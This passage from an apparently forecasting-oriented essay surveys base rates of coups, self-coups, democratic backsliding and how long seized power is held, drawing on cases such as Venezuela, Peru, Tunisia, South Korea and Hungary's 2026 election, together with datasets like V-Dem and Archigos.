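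Selection could produce the same pattern without any such deterrent. Countries prone to coups tend to lose their democracies before those democracies become old, and perhaps before the countries become rich, so the old, wealthy democracies that remain are the less coup-prone ones. In that case, wealth and age might not prevent coups, and the low rate would hold under new conditions only if whatever protected the surviving democracies still worked.

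## Self-coups and executive aggrandizement

The evidence that wealth and age protect democracies is strongest for coups. Elected leaders pose a different threat, because they already command the army and the civil service. Their main obstacles are courts, legislatures, election authorities and the news media, which can overrule them or help replace them. A leader can attack these institutions all at once, in a self-coup, or weaken them one at a time, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela.

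### Venezuela, step by step

Hugo Chávez, a former officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998 with 56% of the vote. His opponents controlled Congress, and the constitution barred him from seeking a consecutive term, so he began by replacing the constitution. Voters approved a constituent assembly in April 1999. In July his supporters won more than 90% of its seats on a much smaller share of the vote. The assembly gave itself the power to dismiss judges, then closed Congress and replaced the Supreme Court. The new constitution lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and allowed one immediate re-election.

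The new court still ruled against the government at times. In 2002 it declined to try officers who had removed Chávez from power for two days that April. His allies in the legislature responded in 2004 by raising the number of justices from 20 to 32 and choosing the new justices. Government sympathizers already held three of the five seats on the election council. When the opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, Chávez's allies won every seat.

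In 2007 Venezuela's government refused to renew the broadcast licence of RCTV, a popular television network that had supported the 2002 coup. Voters narrowly rejected ending presidential term limits that December, but approved it in a second referendum in February 2009.

By then, losing an election had become much less dangerous for the government. Chávez died in 2013, and in December 2015 the opposition won two-thirds of the legislature. Bermeo, writing just after the result, took it as a sign that oppositions could still regain power. But the outgoing legislators appointed 13 justices, and the court then blocked the new legislature's laws. In 2016 the authorities halted a petition to recall Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. In 2017 a new constituent assembly with no opposition members took over lawmaking.

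Rafael Correa followed a similar path in Ecuador at first. As Bermeo recounts, 82% of voters backed his constituent assembly, which sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess. His party held 73% of legislative seats by 2013 and voted to abolish presidential term limits in 2015. But Correa left office in 2017, and his successor restored the limits by referendum a year later. Forecasters who see the early steps should therefore raise their estimate of the risk of breakdown, but not treat it as certain.

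### How the main route changed

*How Democracies Fall Apart* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, attributes 64% of democratic failures between 1946 and 1999 to coups. For 2000–2010, it attributes 40% to populist leaders who won office and then dismantled democracy, about the same share as coups. John Chin and Joe Wright, who helped compile the Colpus coup data, date the change earlier. They wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that coups were the leading cause of democratic breakdown during the Cold War and that self-coups have been the leading cause since the early 1990s.

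A larger share does not have to mean a higher risk. If a democracy's annual risk of breakdown is c by coup and k by takeover, the share of breakdowns due to takeovers is

k / (c + k)

If the coup rate is 2% and the rate of takeovers by elected leaders is 1%, takeovers cause a third of democratic breakdowns. If the coup rate then falls to 0.5%, takeovers cause two-thirds, even though their rate has not changed. Coups became much rarer after the Cold War, so this must explain some of the shift toward takeovers.

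Event counts suggest that k has risen too. Chin and Wright record 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the latest decade. With around 90 democracies in the world, those 15 or so attempts amount to roughly 1.7 per 100 democracy-years. The other 31 are spread over seven decades in which the number of democracies averaged perhaps 50 to 60, a rate of 0.7 to 0.9. The risk per democracy has therefore about doubled, though the number of cases is small.

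Bermeo had reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. She counted five executive coups in democracies during the 1990s (in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) and only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. The conclusions differ partly because most of the recent cases came after her data ended, and probably also because the definitions differ. About 40% of the attempts that Chin and Wright record were efforts to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office, whereas Bermeo meant leaders who suspend the constitution outright.

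Two other datasets are broader. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) combines eight earlier datasets with original research to list rapid, illegitimate power grabs by sitting leaders. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) includes gradual expansions of power and covers autocracies as well as democracies. It counts any large reduction in the constraints on a leader as an incumbent takeover, so many of its cases did not end a democracy.

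| Source | What it counts | Period | Events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bermeo | Executive coups in democracies | 1990–2013 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Chin and Wright | Self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 | 0.6 |
| Goldsmith | Self-coups by any sitting leader | 1950–2022 | 147 | 2.0 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Large reductions in constraints on any leader, sudden or gradual | 1913–2019 | 279 | 2.6 |

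Goldsmith also lists 90 candidate events that did not fully meet the criteria. Including them would raise the count by 61%, so the rate depends heavily on how strictly a researcher applies the criteria. Chin and Wright's count is the closest match for the risk to a democracy, but it leaves out slow takeovers like the one in Venezuela.

### Age protects less against takeovers

Svolik found that the risk of a coup drops sharply as democracies age, but the risk of an incumbent takeover does not. Income and other factors also affected the two risks differently.

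A slow decline in takeover risk would also fit this evidence, so it does not show that the risk stays constant. Chin and Wright describe self-coups as untypical of long-established democracies and think that long experience of democracy protects against them. The earlier count, which found no breakdowns among democracies at least 50 years old, also suggests that age helps. Still, a forecaster who puts an old democracy's coup risk at a twentieth of the world average has no good reason to cut its takeover risk by as much.

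### Two self-coups that worked and one that failed

More than four in five of the self-coup attempts in Chin and Wright's data succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. If 80% of attempts succeed, the recent attempt rate implies about 1.4 successful self-coups per 100 democracy-years, more than the 0.8 successful coups per 100 country-years for all countries over roughly the same decade.

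Leaders who attempt a self-coup have an advantage because officials are used to obeying them. Like other plotters, they also choose when to act, which raises the success rate. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, argue that military backing distinguishes successful self-coups from failed ones. A president who shuts a legislature cannot legally enforce the order, and so depends on people willing to enforce it illegally.

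In Peru, Alberto Fujimori had that backing. On 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and suspending the constitution. The heads of the armed forces publicly supported him, and troops surrounded Congress. Many legislators refused to accept the closure and met in private to swear in the vice-president, Máximo San Román, as president, but no significant part of the state obeyed him. A general who plotted to remove Fujimori that November also failed. In polls, around 80% of the public approved of the self-coup. Pressure from foreign governments was more effective and led Fujimori to hold elections for a new constituent congress, which his supporters won.

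On 25 July 2021, Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, used an emergency clause in the constitution to dismiss the prime minister, Hichem Mechichi, and suspend parliament. Soldiers blocked the parliament's gates and turned away the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, who protested outside. Mechichi stepped down without resisting, and crowds celebrated. The constitution provided for a court that could have ruled on Saied's use of the clause, but politicians had never agreed on its members. When legislators met online in March 2022 and voted to cancel his emergency measures, he dissolved parliament. Judges went on strike that June after he dismissed 57 of them, but by then he had been ruling by decree for months.

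President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted unanimously just after 1 a.m. to demand its repeal, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. Yoon said at about 4:30 a.m. that he would comply.

South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol had prepared for months before he declared martial law. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, traces the plans to March 2024 and describes how he placed former pupils of his high school in senior security posts. Special forces, military intelligence and police all took part in the operation. Troops secured the election commission's offices as planned, but reached the National Assembly too late to seal it.

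People at several levels then stopped them by refusing to cooperate. Civilians gathered at the Assembly and blocked soldiers from the main hall. Some soldiers refused orders or deliberately stalled. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command later testified that he had been ordered to drag lawmakers out and had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that he had refused to help with arrests. The 190 lawmakers who reached the chamber included 18 from Yoon's own party, who voted against him with the rest.

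South Korea complicates the claim that military backing decides the outcome, because several commanders supported Yoon but too few of their subordinates did. According to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. Forecasters should therefore treat the case as a near miss, even though it lasted only six hours.

It also shows how severely a leader can be punished for a failed self-coup. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026. He has appealed, and prosecutors want the death penalty (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). A seven-year sentence for related offences became final in July (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, an appeals court reduced his 30-year sentence for sending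 drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law to 23 years (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). Such severe punishment should deter some leaders, but it also gives a leader who has already begun a self-coup a strong reason not to back down.

All three presidents used soldiers against a legislature, so their cases are more dramatic than most. Only a quarter of the attempts in Chin and Wright's data involved an emergency declaration, and about one in five leaders suspended or annulled the constitution. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections were much more common.

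### Was 6 January a self-coup attempt?

The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is a borderline case under these definitions. The Cline Center's definition of a coup has five requirements: an initiator, a target with real control over national policy, a credible threat to that target's power, illegal or irregular means, and organization. Three weeks after the attack, the Cline Center (2021) classed it as an attempted dissident coup because organized groups had tried to take from Congress the power to certify the election. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) also classed it as an attempted auto-coup, after further evidence about President Donald Trump's role emerged, including testimony to Congress.

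Powell and Thyne's rules do not count the January 6 attack on the US Capitol as a coup attempt, because Trump was already the chief executive. The Loop calls it "coup advocacy" because the crowd could not have carried out a coup itself.

Researchers who say Trump attempted a self-coup differ on which act they mean. Pion-Berlin and colleagues apply the term to the assault on the Capitol, which they argue he instigated. Chin and Wright apply it to his pressure on local officials and Vice-President Mike Pence to overturn the 2020 election result, so on their reading there would have been an attempt even if nobody had marched on the Capitol.

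After the 2020 election, state election officials, the Justice Department and Pence all refused to do what Trump wanted, courts ruled against his fraud claims dozens of times, and the military did not back him. The episode should count in estimates of how often leaders try to stay in office illegally. But it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if an American president ordered troops to close Congress, because Trump gave no such order.

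### Why voters tolerate it

A self-coup can fail in a night, but a leader who takes ten years usually has to keep winning elections. Voters could stop the process, and most people in democracies tell pollsters that they support democracy. Svolik's explanation is that voters value democracy but also care which side wins, and polarization makes the second concern larger. Suppose a voter prefers her own party's candidate by an amount g and dislikes that candidate's undemocratic conduct by an amount d. She will switch sides only if

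d > g

As the parties move apart, g grows for most voters. Fewer of them then switch, even if everyone's attachment to democracy stays the same.

Matthew Graham and Svolik tested this in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They had about 1,700 Americans choose between two hypothetical candidates at a time, and randomly varied the candidates' party, policies and personal background. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported it. Candidates who took such a position lost 11.7% of the vote on average. In pairings that resembled real elections, where candidates differ in party and policy in the usual ways, the loss fell to 3.5%, which would usually change the result only in a close race.

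The choices were hypothetical, and real voters may never hear about a violation or may not believe the reports. Bermeo notes that changes to electoral commissions or district boundaries can seem too arcane to protest, and that leaders can dismiss the judges and journalists who object as special interests. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, studied sixteen cases and similarly found that small, successive abuses divided and disoriented oppositions, and that polarization and control of the legislature also helped leaders weaken democracy.

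Voters sometimes remove leaders who are eroding democracy. Hern and Jacob, in *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, examined 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which such a leader, or the leader's party, sought another term. The incumbent side lost 22 of 54 contests in democracies (41%) but 8 of 51 in autocracies (16%).

These figures help to explain why leaders go after election bodies and courts early. A leader who faced a 41% risk of defeat at each of three elections would survive all three about 21% of the time. If the country became an autocracy after the first win and the risk fell to 16%, the chance of surviving all three would be about 42%. (Real elections are not independent, and popular leaders are more likely to survive every one of them.)

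### Counting a gradual process

Calculating a base rate requires dating each event, which is hard for a gradual takeover like Venezuela's. In their dataset of autocratic regimes, Geddes, Wright and Frantz date the start of Venezuela's autocracy to 2005. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, first lowered the country from "Partly Free" to "Not Free" for 2016. A count of takeovers by decade would therefore place Venezuela's in the 2000s or the 2010s, depending on the source. Counting each step separately would avoid choosing a date, but it would count one takeover as a dozen events.

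In 2017 Bolivia's constitutional court allowed Evo Morales to seek another term, even though voters had rejected this in a 2016 referendum. Chin and Wright do not count this as a self-coup, because he used a constitutional procedure. A leader who captures the court first can therefore be missing from the self-coup data.

Failed attempts at executive aggrandizement are even harder to count than successful ones. A president who tries to pack a court, meets resistance and gives up may never have meant to end democracy, and researchers cannot tell this case from an abandoned takeover. They therefore have no success rate for aggrandizement comparable to the one for coups. V-Dem's researchers avoid the question of intent by identifying sustained falls in a country's democracy score and recording how many end in democratic breakdown.

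## Episodes of autocratization and how often they end in breakdown

Measuring how often backsliding ends in breakdown requires a rule for when a decline starts and stops. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, bases its rule on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which scores each country from 0 to 1 each year on the fairness of its elections and on freedoms such as speech and association.

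### How the method works

An episode of autocratization starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year. It counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10, because smaller movements may be noise in the scores. The episode is over once any of the following happens:

- the score goes five years without another fall of at least 0.01
- it rises by at least 0.03 in a single year
- it rises by at least 0.10 over five years

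If the country started as a democracy, the researchers then decide whether its democracy broke down. They count a breakdown immediately if the country stops holding multiparty elections. If it still holds them, but not freely and fairly, it is an electoral autocracy, and they count a breakdown only once it has held an election as one or remained one for five years.

In a simple case, Argentina's score fell from 0.52 before the army seized power in 1966 to a low of 0.10, according to *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024). The fall of 0.42 was over by 1967, and the score then barely moved until 1972, when it began to rise. It reached 0.57 in 1974, after elections had returned Juan Perón to the presidency. The method therefore records an episode of autocratization in 1966–67 and an episode of democratization from 1972.

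Most of the recent declines have been slower. Dated by this method, Turkey's began in 2007, seven years before its democracy broke down. A dataset that recorded only the breakdown would leave out those seven years of decline.

### The world at the end of 2025

In their latest *Democracy Report*, Nord and colleagues use this method to count 44 countries autocratizing and 18 democratizing in 2025. Twenty years earlier, 12 were autocratizing and 27 were democratizing. The number autocratizing peaked at 50 in 2021.

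The fall from 50 to 44 is weak evidence that the trend has turned. Eleven countries left the list in the latest edition and ten joined it. Four of the eleven had improved, including South Korea, but five had only stopped getting worse. Russia and Turkey are also off the list because their autocracies have stabilized. Recent totals also tend to rise as new data arrive. Cambodia, for example, joined the list only in the 2026 edition, after a decade of small declines had added up to 0.10, and its episode now counts as starting in 2015.

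According to the report, democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level. That figure weights countries by population, so India has a large effect on it. The unweighted average across countries is back to its 1995 level, 10% below its 2012 peak. The unweighted figure is more relevant to a forecaster because base rates count countries.

Of the 44 autocratizing countries, 16 were already autocracies when their decline began. The other 28 were democracies, and 15 of them (54%) have broken down. Of the 13 that remain democracies, including the United States, eight joined the list only in the last two editions.

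Countries that had recently democratized have done worse. In 20 of the 44 episodes, the decline began within five years of a period of democratization. Fourteen of these countries had been democracies. Ten have broken down, and Armenia, Croatia, Moldova and Romania are still democracies. By subtraction, about five of the other 14 democracies have broken down, roughly half the rate. Some of that gap probably reflects timing, because several of the other 14 are early in their decline.

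These percentages don't measure the chance that an episode ends in breakdown, because the episodes on the list are still under way. Countries that recover leave the list, but countries can stay on it after democracy breaks down, as Hungary was still on it seven years after becoming an electoral autocracy. This makes breakdown look more likely than it is. The newest episodes have had little time to end in breakdown, which makes it look less likely.

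### Entering an episode and surviving it

The chance that a democracy enters an episode of autocratization is different from the chance that an episode ends in breakdown, though people often confuse them. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) estimates both for 1900–2019. The table gives the paper's counts and the rates calculated from them.

| | 1900–1992 | 1993–2019 | Whole period |
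|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic country-years at risk of a new episode | 2,186 | 2,188 | 4,374 |
| New episodes | 37 | 59 | 96 |
| Chance of entering an episode, per year | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Completed episodes | 37 | 47 | 84 |
| Episodes ending in breakdown | 29 | 36 | 65 |
| Share ending in breakdown | 78% | 77% | 77% |

A democracy has a 2.2% chance of entering an episode of autocratization in a given year, and 77% of democracies that enter one later break down. Multiplying the two rates gives about a 1.7% chance that a democracy enters an episode in a given year and later breaks down. The figures since 1993 give 2.1%.

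Episodes of autocratization have become more common since the Cold War, but they have not become more likely to end in democratic breakdown. The number of new episodes rose from 0.4 to more than two a year. Much of this increase came from there being more democracies, but the risk of an episode starting in any one democracy also rose by about 60%.

Completed episodes lasted an average of 4.7 years, not counting any years after a breakdown. Boese and colleagues' counts imply that democracies broke down in about 14% of the years they spent in episodes. For a one-year forecast about a country already in an episode, that is a better starting point than the 77% breakdown rate for whole episodes.

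The two stages also differ in some of their predictors. Democracies with courts that could constrain the executive, and those with long democratic experience, were less likely to enter an episode and less likely to break down during one. Higher income went with a lower chance of entering an episode but had no clear link to breakdown during one. Having democratic neighbours had no clear link to entering an episode but went with a lower chance of breakdown during one. The results for income and neighbours are tentative, because both just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, a forecaster who lowers the chance of an episode because a country is rich should not also lower the chance that an episode, once begun, ends in breakdown for the same reason.

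Coups and backsliding also overlap. Maerz and colleagues found at least one coup in more than a third of the episodes that ended in breakdown, usually late in the decline. None of the episodes that democracies survived included a successful coup, but this is partly true by definition, since a successful coup normally ends a democracy.

### Declines too small to count

The 77% figure is high partly because the data exclude mild declines. Suppose 100 democracies start to deteriorate, and 40 of them recover after their democracy scores fall by less than 0.10. The dataset would contain only the other 60 episodes. If 46 of those ended in breakdown, the fatality rate would be 77%, even though only 46% of the democracies that began to deteriorate had broken down.

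These numbers are invented, and the real share of declines that stop early could be higher or lower. Maerz and colleagues publish software that lets anyone investigate this by changing the thresholds.

The 0.10 rule also affects strong and weak democracies differently. Denmark, which scored 0.90 in 2019, could lose 0.10 and remain a healthy democracy, but a country just above the line between democracy and autocracy could cross it with a much smaller fall. In the weakest democracies, a decline large enough to count as an episode may therefore be almost the same as a breakdown.

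Lowering the threshold would add episodes and reduce the share that end in breakdown, but it would hardly change the number of breakdowns. The combined rate of 1.7% a year is therefore more reliable than the episode rate or the breakdown share alone. The 77% figure applies only to countries that meet the full definition, so a forecaster who thinks a country is "backsliding" because its score has slipped by 0.04 should use a lower one.

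### How often democracy returns

A breakdown need not be permanent. Nord and colleagues count an episode as a U-turn if a period of democratization begins within five years of the decline ending and the score then rises by at least 0.10. They chose five years because most countries hold an election within that time, but they call the limit arbitrary.

Two episodes in Argentina show how much the limit matters. In the first, decline ended in 1967 and recovery began in 1972, so it just qualifies as a U-turn. In the second, the junta that seized power in 1976 also ruled for about seven years before democracy returned, but recovery began six years after decline ended, so it does not qualify.

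Of the 204 episodes of autocratization that began and ended between 1900 and 2022, 98 (48%) became U-turns. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 (70%) have. The recent figure is probably too high, because another 40 episodes were still under way and slow declines are more likely to be unfinished. If none of the 40 became U-turns, the recent share would fall to 37%.

These totals include autocracies that became more repressive and then less so. Only 44 of the 98 U-turns began in democracies. In 39 of those 44, democracy broke down before it recovered, and almost all the countries became democracies again. A high rate of breakdown is therefore compatible with frequent recovery. A V-Dem Institute policy brief reports that U-turns restored democracy after 54% of breakdowns in the last 30 years.

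Combining the figures since the Cold War gives a rough rate for lasting breakdowns:

2.7% × 77% × 46% ≈ 1% a year

This is the chance that an average democracy enters an episode, breaks down and does not recover in a U-turn. It includes breakdowns caused by coups as well as by elected leaders, and it overstates the risk for an old, wealthy democracy.

Some recoveries do not last. Zambia's opposition unexpectedly won the 2021 election and reversed years of decline, but the latest *Democracy Report* describes the country as backsliding again. Mali came close to breakdown in 1997–98, recovered, and then lost its democracy in the 2012 coup. The next section covers the rate at which autocracies end after the five-year window.

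### Are the experts too pessimistic?

All these rates depend on scores that rely heavily on expert judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) used more objective indicators, such as how well incumbents perform in elections, and found little evidence of global decline over the previous decade. To explain the difference, they suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic, or that leaders may have begun to undermine democracy in subtler ways that objective indicators miss. They did not rule out a serious global decline, but argued that the existing evidence did not establish one.

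Even a small bias could matter, because the episode method adds up small changes. If experts became slightly harsher every year and lowered a country's score by 0.01 a year, the country would qualify as autocratizing after ten years without any real change. Such bias is a much more plausible explanation for long, shallow declines than for Hungary's loss of 0.45 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index between 2009 and 2025.

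V-Dem's researchers have tested whether pessimism about the world affects how experts see individual countries. For *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those working on the 2024 data. Some 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked a random half about global democracy first, so that it would be on their minds when they assessed their own country.

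Experts who saw the global question first rated the change in their own country's democracy at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 for the others, on a scale from 0 (substantially declined) to 1 (substantially improved). The difference was not statistically significant. As a check, the survey also asked about restaurant quality, and there the global question did make experts more negative, by 0.08.

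Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep the two subjects apart. The result is reassuring but not decisive, because the margin of error for democracy allows for an effect as large as 0.11, and a single survey question is a much weaker influence than years of news about democratic decline.

The researchers then compared the experts' opinions with the changes in their V-Dem scores between 2012 and 2023. The scores followed experts' views of their own country more closely than their views of the world. In a simulation, a group of experts as pessimistic about the world as the real one produced a typical change of −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an equally optimistic group produced 0.04.

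Marquardt and colleagues consider this effect small, but the average change that the surveyed experts recorded on the same indicators was also only −0.03. If the link between pessimism and scores were entirely due to bias, it could explain most or all of the average decline. Experts may instead have become pessimistic about the world because they watched their own country deteriorate. The survey does not show which explanation is right. Most of the researchers belong to V-Dem's own team, so an outside replication would be valuable.

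Objective indicators can also contain large errors and biases, as Marquardt and colleagues point out, and an election result alone does not show whether the government had silenced the press beforehand. Crasnow (2025) argues in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* that objectivity has several distinct aspects, so a measure is not automatically better because it needs fewer expert judgements. Little and Meng replied to their critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had meant to provoke a debate about measurement, not to settle how global democracy had changed.

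Researchers still dispute whether democracy has declined on average worldwide. V-Dem's best estimate is that the number of democracies fell from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025. But 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the 2025 figure could be as low as 74 or as high as 95, which would mean no decline since 2016.

The outcome of this dispute matters less for base rates, because Little and Meng's doubts concern roughly the last decade, while the higher rate of new episodes since the Cold War is measured over 27 years. A forecaster who distrusts all the recent scores could use the 1900–1992 figures instead, which would lower the annual chance of entering an episode that ends in breakdown from 2.1% to 1.3%.

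## How long seized power is held

Some leaders who seize power lose it within days, and others pass it to a chosen successor decades later. Leader survival is how long one person stays in office, while regime survival is how long the same kind of ruling group stays in charge, whoever leads it. Egypt's regime continued after Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981, and Hosni Mubarak, an officer from his inner circle, took over. In Iran, the Shah's regime fell with him when protests drove him out in 1979. A forecaster estimating h, the share of successful seizures that last, has to decide which kind of survival matters.

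### Leaders and regimes

The Archigos dataset records who actually held power in 188 countries and how each leader gained and lost it. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) reports that the median leader between 1875 and 2004 spent 729 days in office, while the mean was 1,523 days. The mean is about twice the median because a few leaders stayed for a very long time, with about one in twenty lasting more than 16 years. These figures are a poor guide to h because they mix dictators with prime ministers who retired or lost an election.

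For regimes, the standard source is the dataset that Geddes, Wright and Frantz introduced in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). It covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Their median lifespan was 14 years. The type of regime depends on who controls policy and appointments:

- in a military regime, a group of officers who can constrain their leader
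- in a personalist regime, one ruler, with or without a uniform
- in a dominant-party regime, a ruling party
- in a monarchy, a royal family

General Idi Amin's Uganda counts as personalist, because he shut most of the army out of decisions.

Military and personalist regimes had a median lifespan of eight years, while dominant-party regimes had a typical lifespan of very roughly 23 years. About 13% of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

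Leaders fall more often than regimes do. Military rulers lost office at a rate of 16–20% a year, depending on the dataset, and monarchs at about 5%. In personalist regimes, leaders and regimes fall at similar rates because the regime usually falls with its ruler. Across all types of dictatorship, the regime survives the leader's departure about half the time.

More than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down in the data of Geddes and colleagues were followed by another autocratic regime, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Using Polity scores, they put the median unbroken stretch of autocracy at 28 years, twice the median for a single regime. The 28-year figure is the better starting point for forecasting how long a country would go without democracy.

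### How dictators lose power

Most dictators who are forced out are removed by people who worked for them. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) examined dictators who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. Of the 303 cases in which Svolik could establish what happened, regime insiders removed the ruler in 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32 rulers, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

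The 68% is a share of forced exits, so insiders removed a smaller share of all dictators. Svolik also calls all these insider removals coups, even when no soldiers took part, as when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. His coups therefore outnumber military coups.

In Svolik's explanation, a dictator rarely controls enough resources to rule alone, so he has to share power with a coalition of generals, party officials or other powerful people. He would like a larger share, and no court can hold him to the bargain. His allies can effectively deter him only by threatening to overthrow him, and an attempt may fail and cost them their lives.

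A simplified calculation shows how a ruler can exploit this. Suppose an ally's position is worth x to him, a successful rebellion would be worth v, and a failed one would leave him with nothing. If p is the chance of success, he rebels only if

p × v > x

If v is 100 and p is 0.5, rebelling has an expected value of 50, so an ally whose position is worth 60 will tolerate a cut to 51. If the ruler's gain then lowers p to 0.4, the expected value of rebelling falls to 40, and the ally will tolerate a further cut to 41. Neither cut is worth rebelling over, but each makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed.

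Svolik distinguishes an early stage, "contested autocracy", when allies can still threaten the ruler, from a later stage, "established autocracy", when they no longer can. Few rulers reach the second stage, because allies often rebel first. Those who reach it tend to stay in power until something other than their allies removes them. Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign invasion and Muammar Gaddafi fell to an uprising.

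Allies can protect themselves better when they can see what the ruler is doing. Politburos and ruling councils with regular meetings and fixed rules make a ruler's power grab easier to detect, and they reassure allies who might otherwise rebel over a misunderstanding. This would help explain why dominant-party regimes outlast juntas. The account assumes that a ruler needs human allies. A later section on AI re-examines that assumption.

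### After a successful coup

Leaders who take power by force are especially likely to lose it by force. In Archigos, leaders who entered office irregularly were more than three times as likely as others to leave irregularly. Goemans and colleagues found that the effects of irregular entry usually faded with time. This fading fits Svolik's two stages, but it could also occur because the weakest rulers fall first.

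*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis by Zhu Qi, finds that leaders who illegally extended their own terms lasted longer than leaders installed by coups. It lists 110 attempts at such extensions since 1945, of which 87 succeeded. The comparison is somewhat unfair to coup leaders, since anyone who reaches the end of a term has already survived the dangerous early years.

Juntas that took power since 2020 have fared differently. In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in January 2022 and lost it to another officer eight months later. In Chad and Gabon, the leaders the army installed held elections and won them. Mali's junta repeatedly postponed a promised vote, and in July 2025 it gave its leader, General Assimi Goïta, a renewable five-year term without an election. Some juntas do leave, as in Niger, where the officers who overthrew the president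 in 2010 handed power to an elected successor the following year.

Guinea-Bissau's junta is staying in power past its promised one-year transition, at least for now. It had scheduled elections for 6 December 2026, within weeks of the transition's planned end. On 26 November, the first anniversary of the coup, General Horta N'Tam postponed them to 26 November 2028. In his decree, he cited a lack of technical, material and financial means, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026).

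Events during that year suggest other motives. allAfrica reported that the authorities suppressed parties and civic groups, and that a referendum approved a constitution that greatly strengthened the presidency. Many observers suspected the ousted president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, of staging the coup to avoid electoral defeat, which he denies. If they were right, the event was closer to a self-coup. But after Embaló announced that he would run again, the junta purged his associates from the army, the government and the civil service, so it now seems to be ruling for itself.

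The historical rates give a rough forecast. If 13% of military regimes fail each year, the junta has about a 76% chance of lasting until the new election date. If N'Tam's own risk of losing power is 16–20% a year, his chance of lasting that long is 64–71%. Guinea-Bissau's long history of coups is a reason to lower both estimates.

Fear of punishment gives rulers another reason to stay. Of the leaders whom domestic opponents removed by irregular means, only about a fifth escaped exile, prison and death in the following year. A negotiated exit is safer. Geddes and colleagues found that 60% of dictators went unpunished when democracy replaced their regime, compared with 27% when another autocracy did. Military regimes are the most likely to negotiate, perhaps because officers can return to their barracks and keep their careers. Personalist rulers have no such fallback, and force ended more than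 80% of the personalist regimes that fell.

### Regimes born of revolution

Several of the most durable modern dictatorships, including those in the Soviet Union and China, came to power through violent social revolution. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), Jean Lachapelle, Steven Levitsky, Lucan Way and Adam Casey compared such regimes with other autocracies from 1900 to 2015 and found that the revolutionary regimes lasted unusually long. Many survived economic failures and foreign pressure that might have brought down an ordinary junta.

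Levitsky and Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) traces the durability of revolutionary regimes to the enemies that revolutionaries make. Seizing land, attacking religious institutions or threatening neighbouring states tends to provoke civil war or invasion. A regime that survives has a ruling party united by the fight and an army that the revolutionaries built themselves. It has also destroyed the landowners, churches and old officer corps around which opponents could have organized. In Svolik's terms, the ruler's allies are less likely to rebel and have fewer outsiders to join them.

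The same process destroys some revolutionary regimes early. The Khmer Rouge provoked Vietnam into an invasion that drove them from power in Cambodia after less than four years. So the expected lifespan of a new revolutionary regime is shorter than that of the regimes that survived this early period. Only about twenty such regimes have existed since 1900, too few to estimate rates precisely.

A general who takes power in a coup, or a president who packs a court, usually inherits an existing army and leaves rival institutions in place, so the 74 years of Soviet rule are a poor basis for estimating how long either would stay in power.

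### Losing an election after years of aggrandizement

Hungary's election of 12 April 2026 ended 16 years of rule by Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats with 53% of the party-list vote, while Fidesz won 52 seats with 39%. Turnout was about 79%, the highest since the country's return to democracy in 1990. Orbán conceded, and power changed hands peacefully.

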